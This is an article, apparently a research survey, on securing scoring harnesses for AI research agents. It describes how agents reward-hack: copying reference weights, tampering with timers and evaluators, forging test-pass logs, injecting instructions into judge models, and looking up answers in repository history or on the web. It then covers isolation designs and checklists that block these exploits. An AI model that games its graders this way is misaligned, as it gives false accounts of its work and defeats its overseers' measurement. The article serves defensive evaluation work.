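# Hardening scoring harnesses against automated research agents

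## What a scoring harness does and how agents exploit it

A scoring harness is the code and infrastructure that runs a piece of work and gives it a score. Machine learning has relied on harnesses for decades. For example, one harness runs an image classifier on new pictures and reports its accuracy, while another times a program and reports how much faster it has become. Research agents are newer. They are AI systems that write and run code over many steps to improve a measured research result. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) gives model weights, optimised code and answers to questions as examples of what such an agent produces. An agent may go through hundreds of versions in one run, and for most of them the harness's score is the only check because no person looks at them.

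Agents have repeatedly raised their scores by taking advantage of the harness instead of doing the work. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, and an exploit is one way of doing it. The definitions in use don't require the agent to know it is cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and counts how often agents take them, includes ordinary optimisation that happens to settle on a badly specified measure. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly says in a 2025 note on cheating in AI evaluations that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. This is the useful definition for someone building a harness, because the score is equally wrong whether or not the agent knew it was cheating.

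In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as typical of how brittle graders are. The exploits were unevenly spread across tasks. On one task, where the agent could run the scoring program itself while it worked, METR found exploits in almost 100% of runs, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. In that one-week replication, o3 exploited the scoring in all ten runs on the same task.

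These numbers are now out of date. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that METR later counted 18 exploits in 789 samples from GPT-5, or 2.3%, although that count pools RE-Bench with a second suite, so it is not directly comparable with the o3 figure. The problem persists, and Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found exploits in 30.5% of sessions on open-ended research tasks in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*. The o3 task is still worth following in detail because it is small and has nearly all the parts of a harness.

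### One cycle of work

The agent first reads the instructions, which ask it to make a script that finetunes a model (trains an existing model further on new data) run as fast as possible. The weights the script produces must stay almost the same as those of a reference model. The agent works in a folder it may change freely, on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The folder, machine and permissions make up the workspace, which is everything the agent can use while it works.

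The agent edits the script and runs the scorer. That program times the script and computes two quantities:

- the score, log(*t*), where *t* is the running time in seconds, and lower is better;
- the distance Σ|*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢʳᵉᶠ|, the sum of the absolute differences between the new weights and the reference weights, which must stay below 5.3 for the attempt to count.

The reference weights define the correct answer here. In other tasks a reference implementation has that role: a trusted, usually slow, program whose output the new one has to match. The timer, the comparison and the rule that combines them form the grader, the part of the harness that decides whether a submission passes or what score it gets. (Many papers call it the verifier.)

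The agent then reads the number and chooses its next attempt. An honest agent might spread the training better over the four processors, remove needless logging, and keep only the changes that lowered the time. At the end the agent submits its work, and its best valid score counts.

An agent can exploit this task by submitting a copy of the reference weights instead of doing the training. Every check still works as designed. The timer records a very short run, and the distance to the reference is zero, but the grader does not check that any training took place.

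The replication's author tried to prevent this by changing the prompt. Forbidding the agent to copy the reference model had no effect. The most effective wording, a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification, reduced exploits to three runs in ten, but the harness would still have accepted the false results from those three. The author ran each wording only ten times and marked the runs with a language model tested on only a few examples, so the results don't show how well warnings work in general.

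Many harnesses separate the score that guides the agent from the score that counts. The agent computes a validation score on data it holds and steers by that, while the harness keeps the test data, and the final score on them, out of its reach. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, describe a full version of this arrangement for 26 engineering tasks, each of which gives an agent between 4 and 18 hours. The agent starts from a working solution, documentation and some example cases. When it submits, the harness freezes only the files that the task has declared as the product. A grader on a separate machine environment, with no network and its own clean copy of the checking code, then runs those files on hidden cases. It converts the raw reward *r* into

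max(0, min(1, (*r* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*)))

where *b* is the reward of the untouched starting solution and *c* an estimate of the best attainable. An agent that hands back what it received therefore scores zero. Some agents did try to tamper with this grader, and none of them gained by it.

### Where exploits enter

Most exploits work because the grader relies on something the agent can influence. The trust boundary separates what the agent can influence from what the grader relies on. In the finetuning task, the correct answer was on the agent's side of this boundary. A popular software repair benchmark had the same flaw. NIST reports that agents searched the history of a code repository and found information about its state after the repair. Removing the answer from the workspace prevents this class of exploit.

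Agents can also exploit timers. Some benchmarks ask for a faster GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor and does one computation, such as a matrix multiplication. The score is the reference's running time divided by the submission's. If the submission runs in the same process as the clock, it can alter the clock. It can also slow down the reference instead. Zhong and colleagues saw a test attacker do this and get a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Running the submission in its own process, with no access to the timer or the reference, prevents both exploits.

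A grader may also accept test results without checking them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, show that the same software-repair benchmark ran its tests inside a container that the submission could modify, and relied on the results the container reported. A submission could therefore turn failures into passes without repairing anything.

Open-ended research gives the agent still more to influence, because an agent that designs the experiment, evaluates it and writes the report controls both the result and the evidence for it. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, which was to certify a model, every AI system built its own evaluation and graded itself. In 51 sessions where the researchers could identify a first step towards an exploit, that step came at a median of 71% of the way through. In 27 of these sessions, the step followed something the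 agent had found, such as exposed labels or a lenient scoring rule, and in the other 24 it came from the agent's own recorded reasoning. A short trial of a harness, or a look at the first hour of a run, would miss many of these steps.

### Why selection finds flaws

An agent can exploit a flaw in the harness without looking for one. If each version of a program has a small chance *p* of triggering a flaw by accident, the chance that at least one of *n* independent versions does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, 200 versions give a chance of 18%, and 8,000 versions give more than 99.9%. If triggering the flaw scores higher than legitimate work, the version that did so ranks first and the search keeps it, so the winning result can be false even when the average version is legitimate.

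*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest measurement of a search exploiting its scorer. The paper studies evolutionary search, in which a language model edits programs, a scorer ranks them, and the best ones go back to the model for more editing. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The scorer did not check that all 300 were scheduled, and the winning program scheduled only 3. It scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 300 scored about 4,400.

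Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended on such a program, but they were enough to create the headline result. With the exploits included, one search method looked 5.06 times as good as drawing independent programs from the same model. Without them, it looked only 1.02 times as good. The formula above is also too optimistic in assuming independence, because a kept exploit becomes the parent of the next versions. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs were all the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates scored at its level.

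An exploit can also displace legitimate work. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which entries to drop from a language model's cache, its store of intermediate results, when space runs short. At iteration 1,073, the leading program contained a genuine rule of a promising kind. By iteration 1,264, the search had discarded that rule in favor of a new leading program, which contained changes to code that a comment marked as off-limits. These changes stopped the program from trimming the cache to its allotted size, so it scored as well as a model with no compression because it was hardly compressing anything.

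An exploit that yields a small gain is harder to notice than one that raises the score to five times the baseline. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for caching rules that produced programs that under-reported their own memory use. After fifty rounds, the evaluator scored them 3 to 5.1% above a simple first-in, first-out rule, a gain that could easily pass for a real improvement.

Selection can exploit a flaw only if the scorer has one. Two of Oved and colleagues' tasks were geometry problems whose scorers validate the output, and none of the 120 winners on either was degenerate. But a batch of runs without exploits is weaker evidence of a sound scorer than it may seem. When the team repeated the scheduling task with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winners they checked placed every transaction, even though the scorer still had its flaw.

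Selection also inflates scores when there is no exploit. In Cole and colleagues' benchmark, final submissions scored an average of 18 points higher on test cases the agents could use than on hidden ones, and exploit attempts were far too rare to explain the gap. Agents had mostly fitted their work to the visible cases. Overfitting and exploits mislead leaderboard readers in similar ways, but fixing one doesn't fix the other, so a harness needs fresh test cases to counter overfitting as well as an isolated grader to stop submissions from rewriting their own results.

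### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

A grader can err by accepting an exploit or by rejecting honest work. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate exploit attempts that the grader accepts, and the legitimate pass rate is the share of honest attempts that it accepts. Neither rate means much alone, since a grader that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero even though it also rejects all honest work.

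Tightening a grader against exploits can easily make it reject legitimate solutions without anyone noticing. When Zhong and colleagues had language models patch the grader of a kernel benchmark, they checked each patch by confirming that one reference solution still passed. The patches blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, which the check missed because the reference solution did not use it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of check when an agent builds new benchmark tasks. The harness runs each task's reference solution and admits the task only if the solution scores at least 0.9. This catches a grader that is broken for every solution, but it cannot catch one that fails only on methods its designers did not think of.

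Research is meant to find those methods. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems arriving at solutions nobody expected, including both discoveries and exploits. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, players thought the operator might have made a mistake, and a grader that treated surprise as evidence of cheating would have rejected the move.

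The two errors also do different kinds of damage under repeated selection. An accepted exploit ranks at the top and gets copied into later submissions. When an honest submission fails by bad luck, the agent loses one attempt and can try again. But if the grader rejects a whole class of honest methods, the agent will learn from its scores to avoid them, and the final results won't show which methods it gave up.

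Each defence therefore has to keep both rates where they should be. Its value also depends on two other things, the first being whether it still works against a more capable agent. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass, and more capable models generally cheated on them more. A defence that stopped last year's agents may therefore fail against today's more capable ones.

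The other is how much the defence reduces research throughput, meaning the number of honest attempts the harness can score in a given time and budget. This can depend a great deal on the design. To audit their scheduling runs, Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only when it was about to take the lead, which came to about six of the roughly 200 programs in each run. They point out that storing one coverage number per program during the search would have made even those re-runs unnecessary.

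## Mapping what the agent can read, change and influence

Hardening a harness starts with drawing its trust boundary, because the boundary shows which defences the harness needs. A reviewer does this mostly by reading code, listing everything the score depends on, such as the correct answers, the grading program, the libraries it loads and the files it reads. The reviewer then works out whether the agent could read, change or otherwise influence each one. Wang and colleagues recommend asking of every input to the scorer, "what if the agent controlled this?"

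Reading and changing need separate checks, because a barrier against one may not prevent the other. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found an example in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark in which agents add features and fix bugs. The agent had access to the password-protected archive that held the tests. The password kept the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so it could score 100% without doing any of the work. An agent can also influence its score without touching the grader. For example, if the grader searches a program's printed output for the word "passed", an agent that can print text there can affect the score.

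### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported exploits and sorted their root causes into eight classes. For each class, the table gives one example from the benchmarks they examined and a design rule drawn mostly from their recommendations.

| Flaw class | Example | Design rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor isolation | SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, runs its tests in the same container where the agent has just worked with administrator rights. | Run the grader in an environment the agent could never change, and copy the submission into it. |
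| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena, a set of network-management tasks, has 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository. | Keep the answers, and anything that would let an agent work them out, off every file system and network route it can reach. |
| Agent-controlled code run by the evaluator | AgentBench, a collection of mixed tasks, has a database grader that runs some answers as Python code. | Parse answers as data in a fixed format. If the task calls for running code, run it apart from the grader. |
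| Injection into a judge model | WebArena, a web-navigation benchmark, pastes the agent's answer straight into the prompt of the language model that grades it. The answer can therefore contain instructions to that model. | Use a deterministic check where one exists. Otherwise mark off the agent's text, fix the format of the verdict and compare it with a rule-based check. |
| Weak string matching | WebArena also accepts some answers merely for containing the right word or number, so a long list of guesses can pass. | Require an exact or nearly exact match for short answers. |
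| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, turns a crash during scoring into a missing score, which later code does not treat as a failure. | Count crashes, missing values and skipped checks as failures. |
| Trust in untrusted output | FrontierSWE, a set of long programming tasks, takes the score from a file in a folder where the agent can write. | Compute the score from the submission, in a place the agent cannot reach. |
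| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives the container for its database tasks control over other containers on the host machine, which those tasks never need. | Grant only the permissions and network access the task needs. |

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified as their example of poor isolation, but elsewhere they list its major flaw as trust in untrusted output. A reviewer doesn't need to choose between the labels, because running the tests outside the agent's container and ignoring results from inside it would address both problems.

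Poor isolation requires the agent and grader to share an environment, but agent-controlled code can reach a grader on a separate machine as part of a submission. Moving the grader there is therefore not enough if it runs whatever code the agent submits.

Excessive permissions rarely break a harness on their own, but they make other flaws worse. In AgentBench, an agent that got its code to run in the database grader could then have taken over the host machine. The rule for judge models, marking off the agent's text, is weaker than the other rules because it makes injection harder but doesn't rule it out. According to Wang and colleagues, only deterministic scoring removes the problem entirely.

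### Two checklists

Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups:

- isolation (six questions), which also covers shipped answers and untrusted output;
- input handling (four), on how the grader parses what the agent hands over;
- robustness of judge models (five);
- robustness of scoring (five), including whether crashed tasks stay in the denominator;
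- evaluation logic (three), including whether the harness ever calls the validation functions it imports;
- sandbox permissions (five);
- adversarial testing (two), which calls for a hostile review of the scoring code and an attack on the whole pipeline.

The question about a null agent, which returns an empty response to every task, is perhaps the most useful for the effort it takes. Any task on which this agent scores above zero has a gap in its scoring logic. Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, and the grader passes the agent if the booking database stays unchanged. The null agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found a published result for anything they would count as a trivial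 agent in only one.

Wang and colleagues would let the agent and grader share an environment if operating-system permissions keep them apart. This is one of their less convincing recommendations, since their own patching results suggest it should be a last resort.

The earlier Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, covers a wider problem: whether a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It rests on two equivalences:

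the agent has the ability ⇔ it completes the task ⇔ the grader passes it.

Zhu and colleagues call the left-hand equivalence task validity and the right-hand one outcome validity. Their checklist has ten items on task validity, twenty on outcome validity and thirteen on how to report results. The outcome items are grouped by grading method, so the ones on string matching don't apply to a harness that only runs unit tests.

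Because an equivalence works in both directions, this checklist also covers harnesses that fail honest agents. It has items on rate limits, interrupted services and websites that change after a benchmark's release. Website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a desktop-computing benchmark, and lowered one agent's measured success by 28 percentage points. The Agent-Eval Checklist has very little on failing honest agents but is much more thorough on security. The older list has no item on the agent's permissions, and its main isolation item concerns access to the correct answers, not whether the agent can alter the test results. Someone building a harness has good reason to use both, the older one mainly to protect the legitimate pass rate and the newer one mainly to lower the attack success rate.

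CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications with known security holes. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes how they used the older checklist to revise the benchmark.

One type of task required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server. In pilot runs, an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for the job, kept succeeding at a task that should have been hard for it. The team found that the agent was contacting the server itself, over the internal network connecting the containers. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the web application, which affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%.

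Another type of task required an attack that extracts data from a database by measuring how long queries take. The grader looked in the database log for a command that causes a delay, but the command could appear there without running. The revised grader requires the agent to produce data from a particular column. The change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%. The post attributes the whole drop to preventing cheating, but it gives no pass rate for honest attacks, so some of the drop could have occurred because the new requirement is harder to meet.

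The revision also fixed two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success. It now generates secrets when a task starts instead of storing them in the code, in case the code is in a new model's training data. An agent can reproduce answers from its training data even without network access.

The two accounts of the revision link the same fixes to different checklist items. For example, the paper credits the server fix to the item on providing an automatic solver, while the post credits it to the item on pilot experiments. The pilot runs and the team's suspicion of an implausibly good result seem to have contributed more to the fixes than any single checklist item.

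### A map for an image classifier

A hypothetical, carelessly designed harness has 40 tasks. In each one, an agent trains an image classifier on a different dataset and reports the classifier's accuracy on a test set. Everything is in one container with open internet access, and the agent runs the evaluation script itself. The script writes the accuracy to a results file, and the harness copies that number to a leaderboard.

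For *n* test images, with true labels *y*ᵢ and predictions *ŷ*ᵢ, the accuracy is

(1/*n*) Σ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ],

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The agent is supposed to raise this number by improving *ŷ*. It could also learn or change *y*, remove difficult images from the set, alter the program that computes the sum, or overwrite the result. The map has to cover all of these.

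| What the agent touches | Its access | Does the score depend on it? | Flaw class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Files** | | | |
| Training images and labels | Read, change | Only through the model | None |
| Test images | Read, change | Yes | Poor isolation |
| Test labels | Read, change | Yes | Answers shipped with the test |
| Script that split the data | Read | Yes, if it reveals which public images are in the test set | Answers shipped with the test |
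| Weights and prediction code | Write | Yes | Agent-controlled code, if the grader runs it in its own process |
| Evaluation script and its libraries | Read, change | Yes | Poor isolation |
| Results file | Write | Yes | Trust in untrusted output |
| Training logs | Write | No | None |
| **Processes** | | | |
| Training | Full control | Only through the model | None |
| Evaluation | Start, influence | Yes | Poor isolation |
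| **Network routes** | | | |
| Download site for libraries and pretrained weights | Read | Yes, if the evaluation loads those libraries | Poor isolation |
| Rest of the internet | Read, send | Yes, if labelled copies of the test images are online | Excessive permissions, answers shipped with the test |
| Copying of the result to the leaderboard | Influence, through the results file | Yes | Trust in untrusted output |

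The next step is to rank the flaws by how many tasks each would compromise. Suppose 30 of the 40 datasets are public and one has an error in its own scoring rule.

1. The writable evaluation script, libraries and results file compromise all 40 tasks, and one exploit works on every task without any changes.
2. Running the submission's code inside the grader's process also compromises all 40.
3. Readable test labels compromise all 40 too, but the agent has to match labels to images in each task.
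4. Open internet access compromises the 30 tasks with public datasets.
5. The scoring error compromises one task.

Wang and colleagues found a similar split in real harnesses, where most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than some other types of flaw but tended to affect every task. The number of open flaws is therefore a poor measure of progress, since a team could fix dozens of task-specific bugs and leave the harness almost as exposed as before.

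MLE-bench is close to this example. File permissions protected the folder that held its test labels, but the original datasets were public and the split script always divided them in the same way, so an agent could work out the hidden labels without opening the folder. This exposed 74 of the 75 competitions. The split script and the internet belong on the map because a reviewer who listed only the answer file would have marked the labels as safe.

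A better design would keep the test images, labels and evaluation script in the grader's own environment. The submitted model would run in a separate process that has no network access, receives the images but not the labels, and returns only a list of predictions. The grader would check that the list has exactly one valid prediction per image, compute the accuracy itself and ignore any figure the agent reports. Loading the weights also needs care, because some file formats can run code when opened. The score would still depend on what the agent submits, but the grader would handle the predictions only as data. The tasks that use the 30 public datasets would still need new test data, because the agent may have downloaded the labelled images while training or the underlying model may have memorised them.

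### What a checklist misses

A checklist finds flaws of the types its makers already knew about. Wang and colleagues built their classes of flaw from past incidents and acknowledge that the list may not cover new ways of evaluating agents. A yes-or-no answer also depends on how well the reviewer understands the harness. Zhu and colleagues judged that SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and OSWorld kept agents away from the correct answers and had no known vulnerabilities. BenchJack, an auditing program that Wang and colleagues built around a coding agent, later found exploits for nearly every task in all three. NIST also reported that agents on SWE-bench searched the repository history, where the answers were available.

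Zhu and colleagues recorded that τ-bench had no vulnerabilities and a secure evaluation process, although they had themselves shown that an agent could pass 38% of its airline tasks by doing nothing. They had caught this problem under other checklist items, so the checklist as a whole worked, but anyone who read only the security item would have got the wrong impression.

The other limit is effort, which grows in proportion to the number of harnesses. Each revision can move the trust boundary, so every new version needs another pass. A team that revised 20 harnesses monthly and repeated all 30 questions each time would answer 7,200 questions a year. It could save effort by updating the map with every code change and repeating only the questions that the change affects, but it would then be more likely to miss a flaw made up of several harmless-looking parts.

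## Separating the agent from the grader and the answers

A harness needs to separate the agent from the grader so that the agent can't change it, as it could in the image-classifier example, and from the answers so that the agent can't read them.

To keep the agent from changing the grader, the harness stores a clean copy of the grading code outside the workspace and runs it in a separate process, container or machine. The result also has to come back through a channel the submission cannot write to. To keep the agent from reading the answers, the harness removes test labels and reference solutions from everything the agent can open, including the repository history and often the open web.

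### Testing each separation alone

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) switched the two separations on and off independently in three small machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tabular data, classifying CIFAR-10 images and classifying the sentiment of sentences. In each task the agent gets a training script, an evaluation script and the data, and may propose edits to any of the files. The harness applies the edits to a fresh copy of the workspace, runs both scripts and logs which files they open.

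The paper calls its four combinations of defences regimes. The last two columns show how often a scripted attacker succeeded.

| Regime | Grading code that counts | Test data during training | Tampering with the evaluator | Reading test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mutable | The agent's editable copy | Open | 100% | 100% |
| evalhashlock | A clean copy outside the workspace | Open | 0% | 100% |
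| train_deny | The agent's editable copy | Blocked | 100% | 0% |
| full_locked | A clean copy outside the workspace | Blocked | 0% | 0% |

The attacker made 120 runs per regime with each of two language models, and the outcome never varied. Since the attacks followed a script, the repetitions provide little evidence about other attacks.

When the evaluator is locked, the agent can still edit the evaluation script, but the harness computes the score with its own copy, so the zeros for tampering follow from the design. The more useful result is that the defences don't overlap at all, so a team that only locked its evaluator would leave the test labels as exposed as before.

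Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents whose only instruction was to improve the metric. Two versions of these agents, with different prompts, made a total of 240 runs per regime and model. The agents tampered with the evaluation in half of the runs and never opened test data during training. The tampering worked in both regimes where the agent's copy of the script determined the score.

The 50% figure calls for caution. It was the same for both language models, and each version of the agent accounted for half of the runs, so one version's prompt may have produced tampering every time and the other's never. The figure also counts any edit to the evaluation script, whatever its purpose. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen with 7 billion. Both are tiny by current standards, so the fact that they left the test labels alone is poor evidence about stronger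 agents.

The study's defences also work only at the level of files. The file logging runs inside the training process and can miss a read by a subprocess. The study does not cover attacks on the operating system.

With these agents, the two regimes that lock the evaluator raised the median running time by roughly 25–31%, so a given amount of machine time allows 20–24% fewer runs. With a control agent that changed nothing, turning on both defences added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to working agents triggering more evaluations, and therefore more trusted checks. Blocking the test data alone added a few per cent, so nearly all of the extra time came from the separate grader.

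The control runs also show why a harness shouldn't treat every mismatch as cheating. In 11 of the control agent's 240 runs in the mutable regime, the metric from the workspace differed from the trusted one without any tampering.

### Why restoring the test files is not enough

Atinafu and Cohen could protect their grader by keeping clean copies of a few scripts. Software-repair benchmarks are harder to protect because their tests have to run the agent's code. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes a real bug from a public project and submits its changes to the project's files as a patch. The harness applies the patch and runs the project's tests.

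An agent could rewrite the tests, so SWE-bench restores every file listed in the official test patch before running them. Wang and colleagues show that this leaves in place any other file the agent has added. The test runner loads certain settings files automatically, and one added by the agent can change the outcome the runner reports for each test. The results can therefore be false even when every official test file is in its original state.

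Adding that settings file to the list would not fix the design, because a test run also depends on libraries, command-line tools and whatever the submitted code does once it starts. The submission can affect all of these because it shares an environment with the tests, so fixing vulnerabilities one at a time tends to fail on poorly isolated benchmarks.

A fresh container doesn't solve the problem either. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that SWE-bench already applies the patch in one. The harness then reads the test results from the log, where the submission's code can print lines that look like passes. The harness detects these fake passes only if the test command also ends with an error.

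They found similar gaps in other harnesses. Inspect AI, a general evaluation framework, runs its scorers outside the agent's sandbox, but a scorer that has to execute the agent's code usually runs it inside that sandbox. METR's Task Standard puts the scoring code in the agent's container and relies on separate user accounts. DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, has a separate grading environment but applies the agent's patch there before testing, so any file the patch adds is present when the tests run.

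In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each type of barrier would achieve alone. They examined 419 exploit episodes across 178 tasks, which human reviewers had confirmed in public agent runs, and assessed which barriers would have made each exploit impossible. A separate environment for the grader was by far the most effective. It would have protected 82–95% of the exposed tasks in each of four exploit categories: seeing protected information, altering something the grader relies on, passing material to the grader outside the permitted handoff, and supplying the reward directly.

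Giving the agent an unprivileged user account blocked the exploit in roughly half of the exposed tasks in the first two of these categories. Making the task files read-only blocked it in about a third of the tasks where the agent altered something the grader relies on. No barrier helped with graders that treat a failure as a pass or whose criteria are too weak.

These estimates come from tracing old exploits, not from rerunning the agents. An agent that found one route closed might have tried another, so the real reductions could be smaller.

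### Judging the results somewhere else

Houlamy and colleagues built a framework called SplitBench that runs the tests in one place and judges the results in another. One DeepSWE task shows how it works. The agent has to extend a small programming language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2], which takes every second letter, gives "ace". An ordinary test evaluates the expression and compares the result with "ace" in the same environment, so the submission's code can interfere with the comparison. SplitBench divides the work differently:

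1. When the agent stops, the framework collects the files it changed in the folders meant for its work and leaves everything else behind.
2. It copies those files onto a fresh copy of the original environment, with no network access.
3. A small program in that environment, the adapter, evaluates the expression and sends back the value. The adapter contains no expected answers.
4. A trusted program outside, the oracle, compares the value with "ace" and decides whether the submission passes.

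The submission's code may take over the whole test environment, including the adapter, and send back any output. Falsely reporting that the tests passed has no effect, because the oracle checks only values. The code has to produce "ace" for an input it first receives during grading, which usually requires a working solution if the task is well tested.

AI coding agents converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 and just under two hours per task. To check that honest work still passed, the team ran the same submissions through the old and new graders, which agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. Agents took about as long as before. The median attempt rose from 152 to 157 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 279 to 280 seconds for GPT 6.1 Sol. These times measure the agents' work, so they give little indication of how much grading time the fresh environments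 add.

During the conversion, the agents wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none, but SplitBench's result was guaranteed because the team admitted a converted task only if it rejected its attacks.

A later campaign gives a better estimate. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked each task once with only a description of the design and once with the grading code as well. Its own safeguards stopped some attempts. Of the 307 attempts it completed, 64 (21%) passed. The success rate was 25% with the grading code and 16% without it.

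None of those 64 passes exploited a flaw in the framework. In 47, the original tests were too weak; one, for example, checked only whether the right number appeared somewhere in a file. Another 12 relied on public answers, two on mistakes in the conversion, and three on code that imitated the requested feature. The attacker's instructions forbade escaping its container or attacking the framework's network components, so the campaign did not test those boundaries.

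SplitBench makes an exception to this design in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks. There it still accepts the ordinary test runner's report on regression tests, which check that existing features work. Forging that report alone isn't enough for a submission to pass, but it could hide that the submission broke an existing feature.

Some harnesses keep the tests and the answers on the machine where the submission runs and restrict what the submission can do. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, the grader rebuilds the program from source and runs it under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the reward. It stops the agent's processes before computing the score and gives zero if fewer tests ran than expected. *sudo L7* (2026), which uses a language model to grade software work, copies the marking criteria into the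 container only after the agent's turn ends. It also makes the grader ignore any instruction files the agent left behind. These measures take less work than a redesign, but they depend on the agent's code being unable to bypass the machine's permissions.

Every separate grader also needs a rule for which of the agent's outputs it accepts. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) treats the list of permitted outputs as part of the defence, because a list that is too broad lets tampered inputs or programs reach the grader along with the agent's work. It first drafts the list from the files that the reference solution changes. This is a sensible start, but an honest agent may need a file that the reference solution did not. SplitBench had a similar problem when two converted tasks wrongly rejected seven submissions for containing symbolic links, a type of file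 shortcut.

### Keeping answers out of reach

Software-repair tasks come from bugs that somebody has already fixed, so the answer usually exists somewhere. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the AI coding company Cursor, measured how often agents look it up. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which had passed. By its count, the model retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

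Cursor then built a stricter harness that replaces the repository's history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks network access except for downloads from approved package registries. For models with several effort settings, the table gives the highest.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
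| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

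Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, ranks second of these five models on the multilingual benchmark in the standard harness and last in the strict one, so leaked answers can change models' rankings as well as inflate their scores. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models cheat far more, although the GPT models didn't show the same escalation.

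The scores drop by much less than the amount of lookup would suggest. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro used a retrieved fix, those successes account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14.1 points. The model could apparently pass most of those tasks anyway, either by solving them or by recalling the fix from training. The strict harness also blocks honest uses of the web, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with cheating. Jain also notes that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that Cursor's copies of the tasks predated an update that removed future history from SWE-bench.

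Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how the AI company Poolside found such leaks one after another. Over a weekend, the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model in training rose 20%, to about 64%, with no similar gain on other benchmarks. The model had been reading the fixes from the repository history, so the team removed that history. Agents also looked up the projects on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, another code host and package registries, though not all of these attempts worked.

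Blocking GitHub also interfered with the harness, which needed it to install software for the agent and the grader. Agents have legitimate reasons to use GitHub as well, such as reading a library's source code. Some tasks need the web, including one that requires downloading a video. Some searches are also hard to classify as cheating or legitimate research. On a computer-graphics task, an agent found a published program that had inspired the task but was not a copy of the answer. Adams and colleagues did not think they could dismiss this as cheating, since relating a problem to one already solved is a normal engineering skill.

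A harness can solve the installation problem fairly simply by restricting network access only after setup. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repair failing online services, allows internet access while trusted code sets up the task, then limits it to model providers and package hosts before the agent starts. A harness that blocks the network this way should also check for web search that runs on the model provider's servers, because that traffic never passes through the agent's container. SplitBench disables such searches by default.

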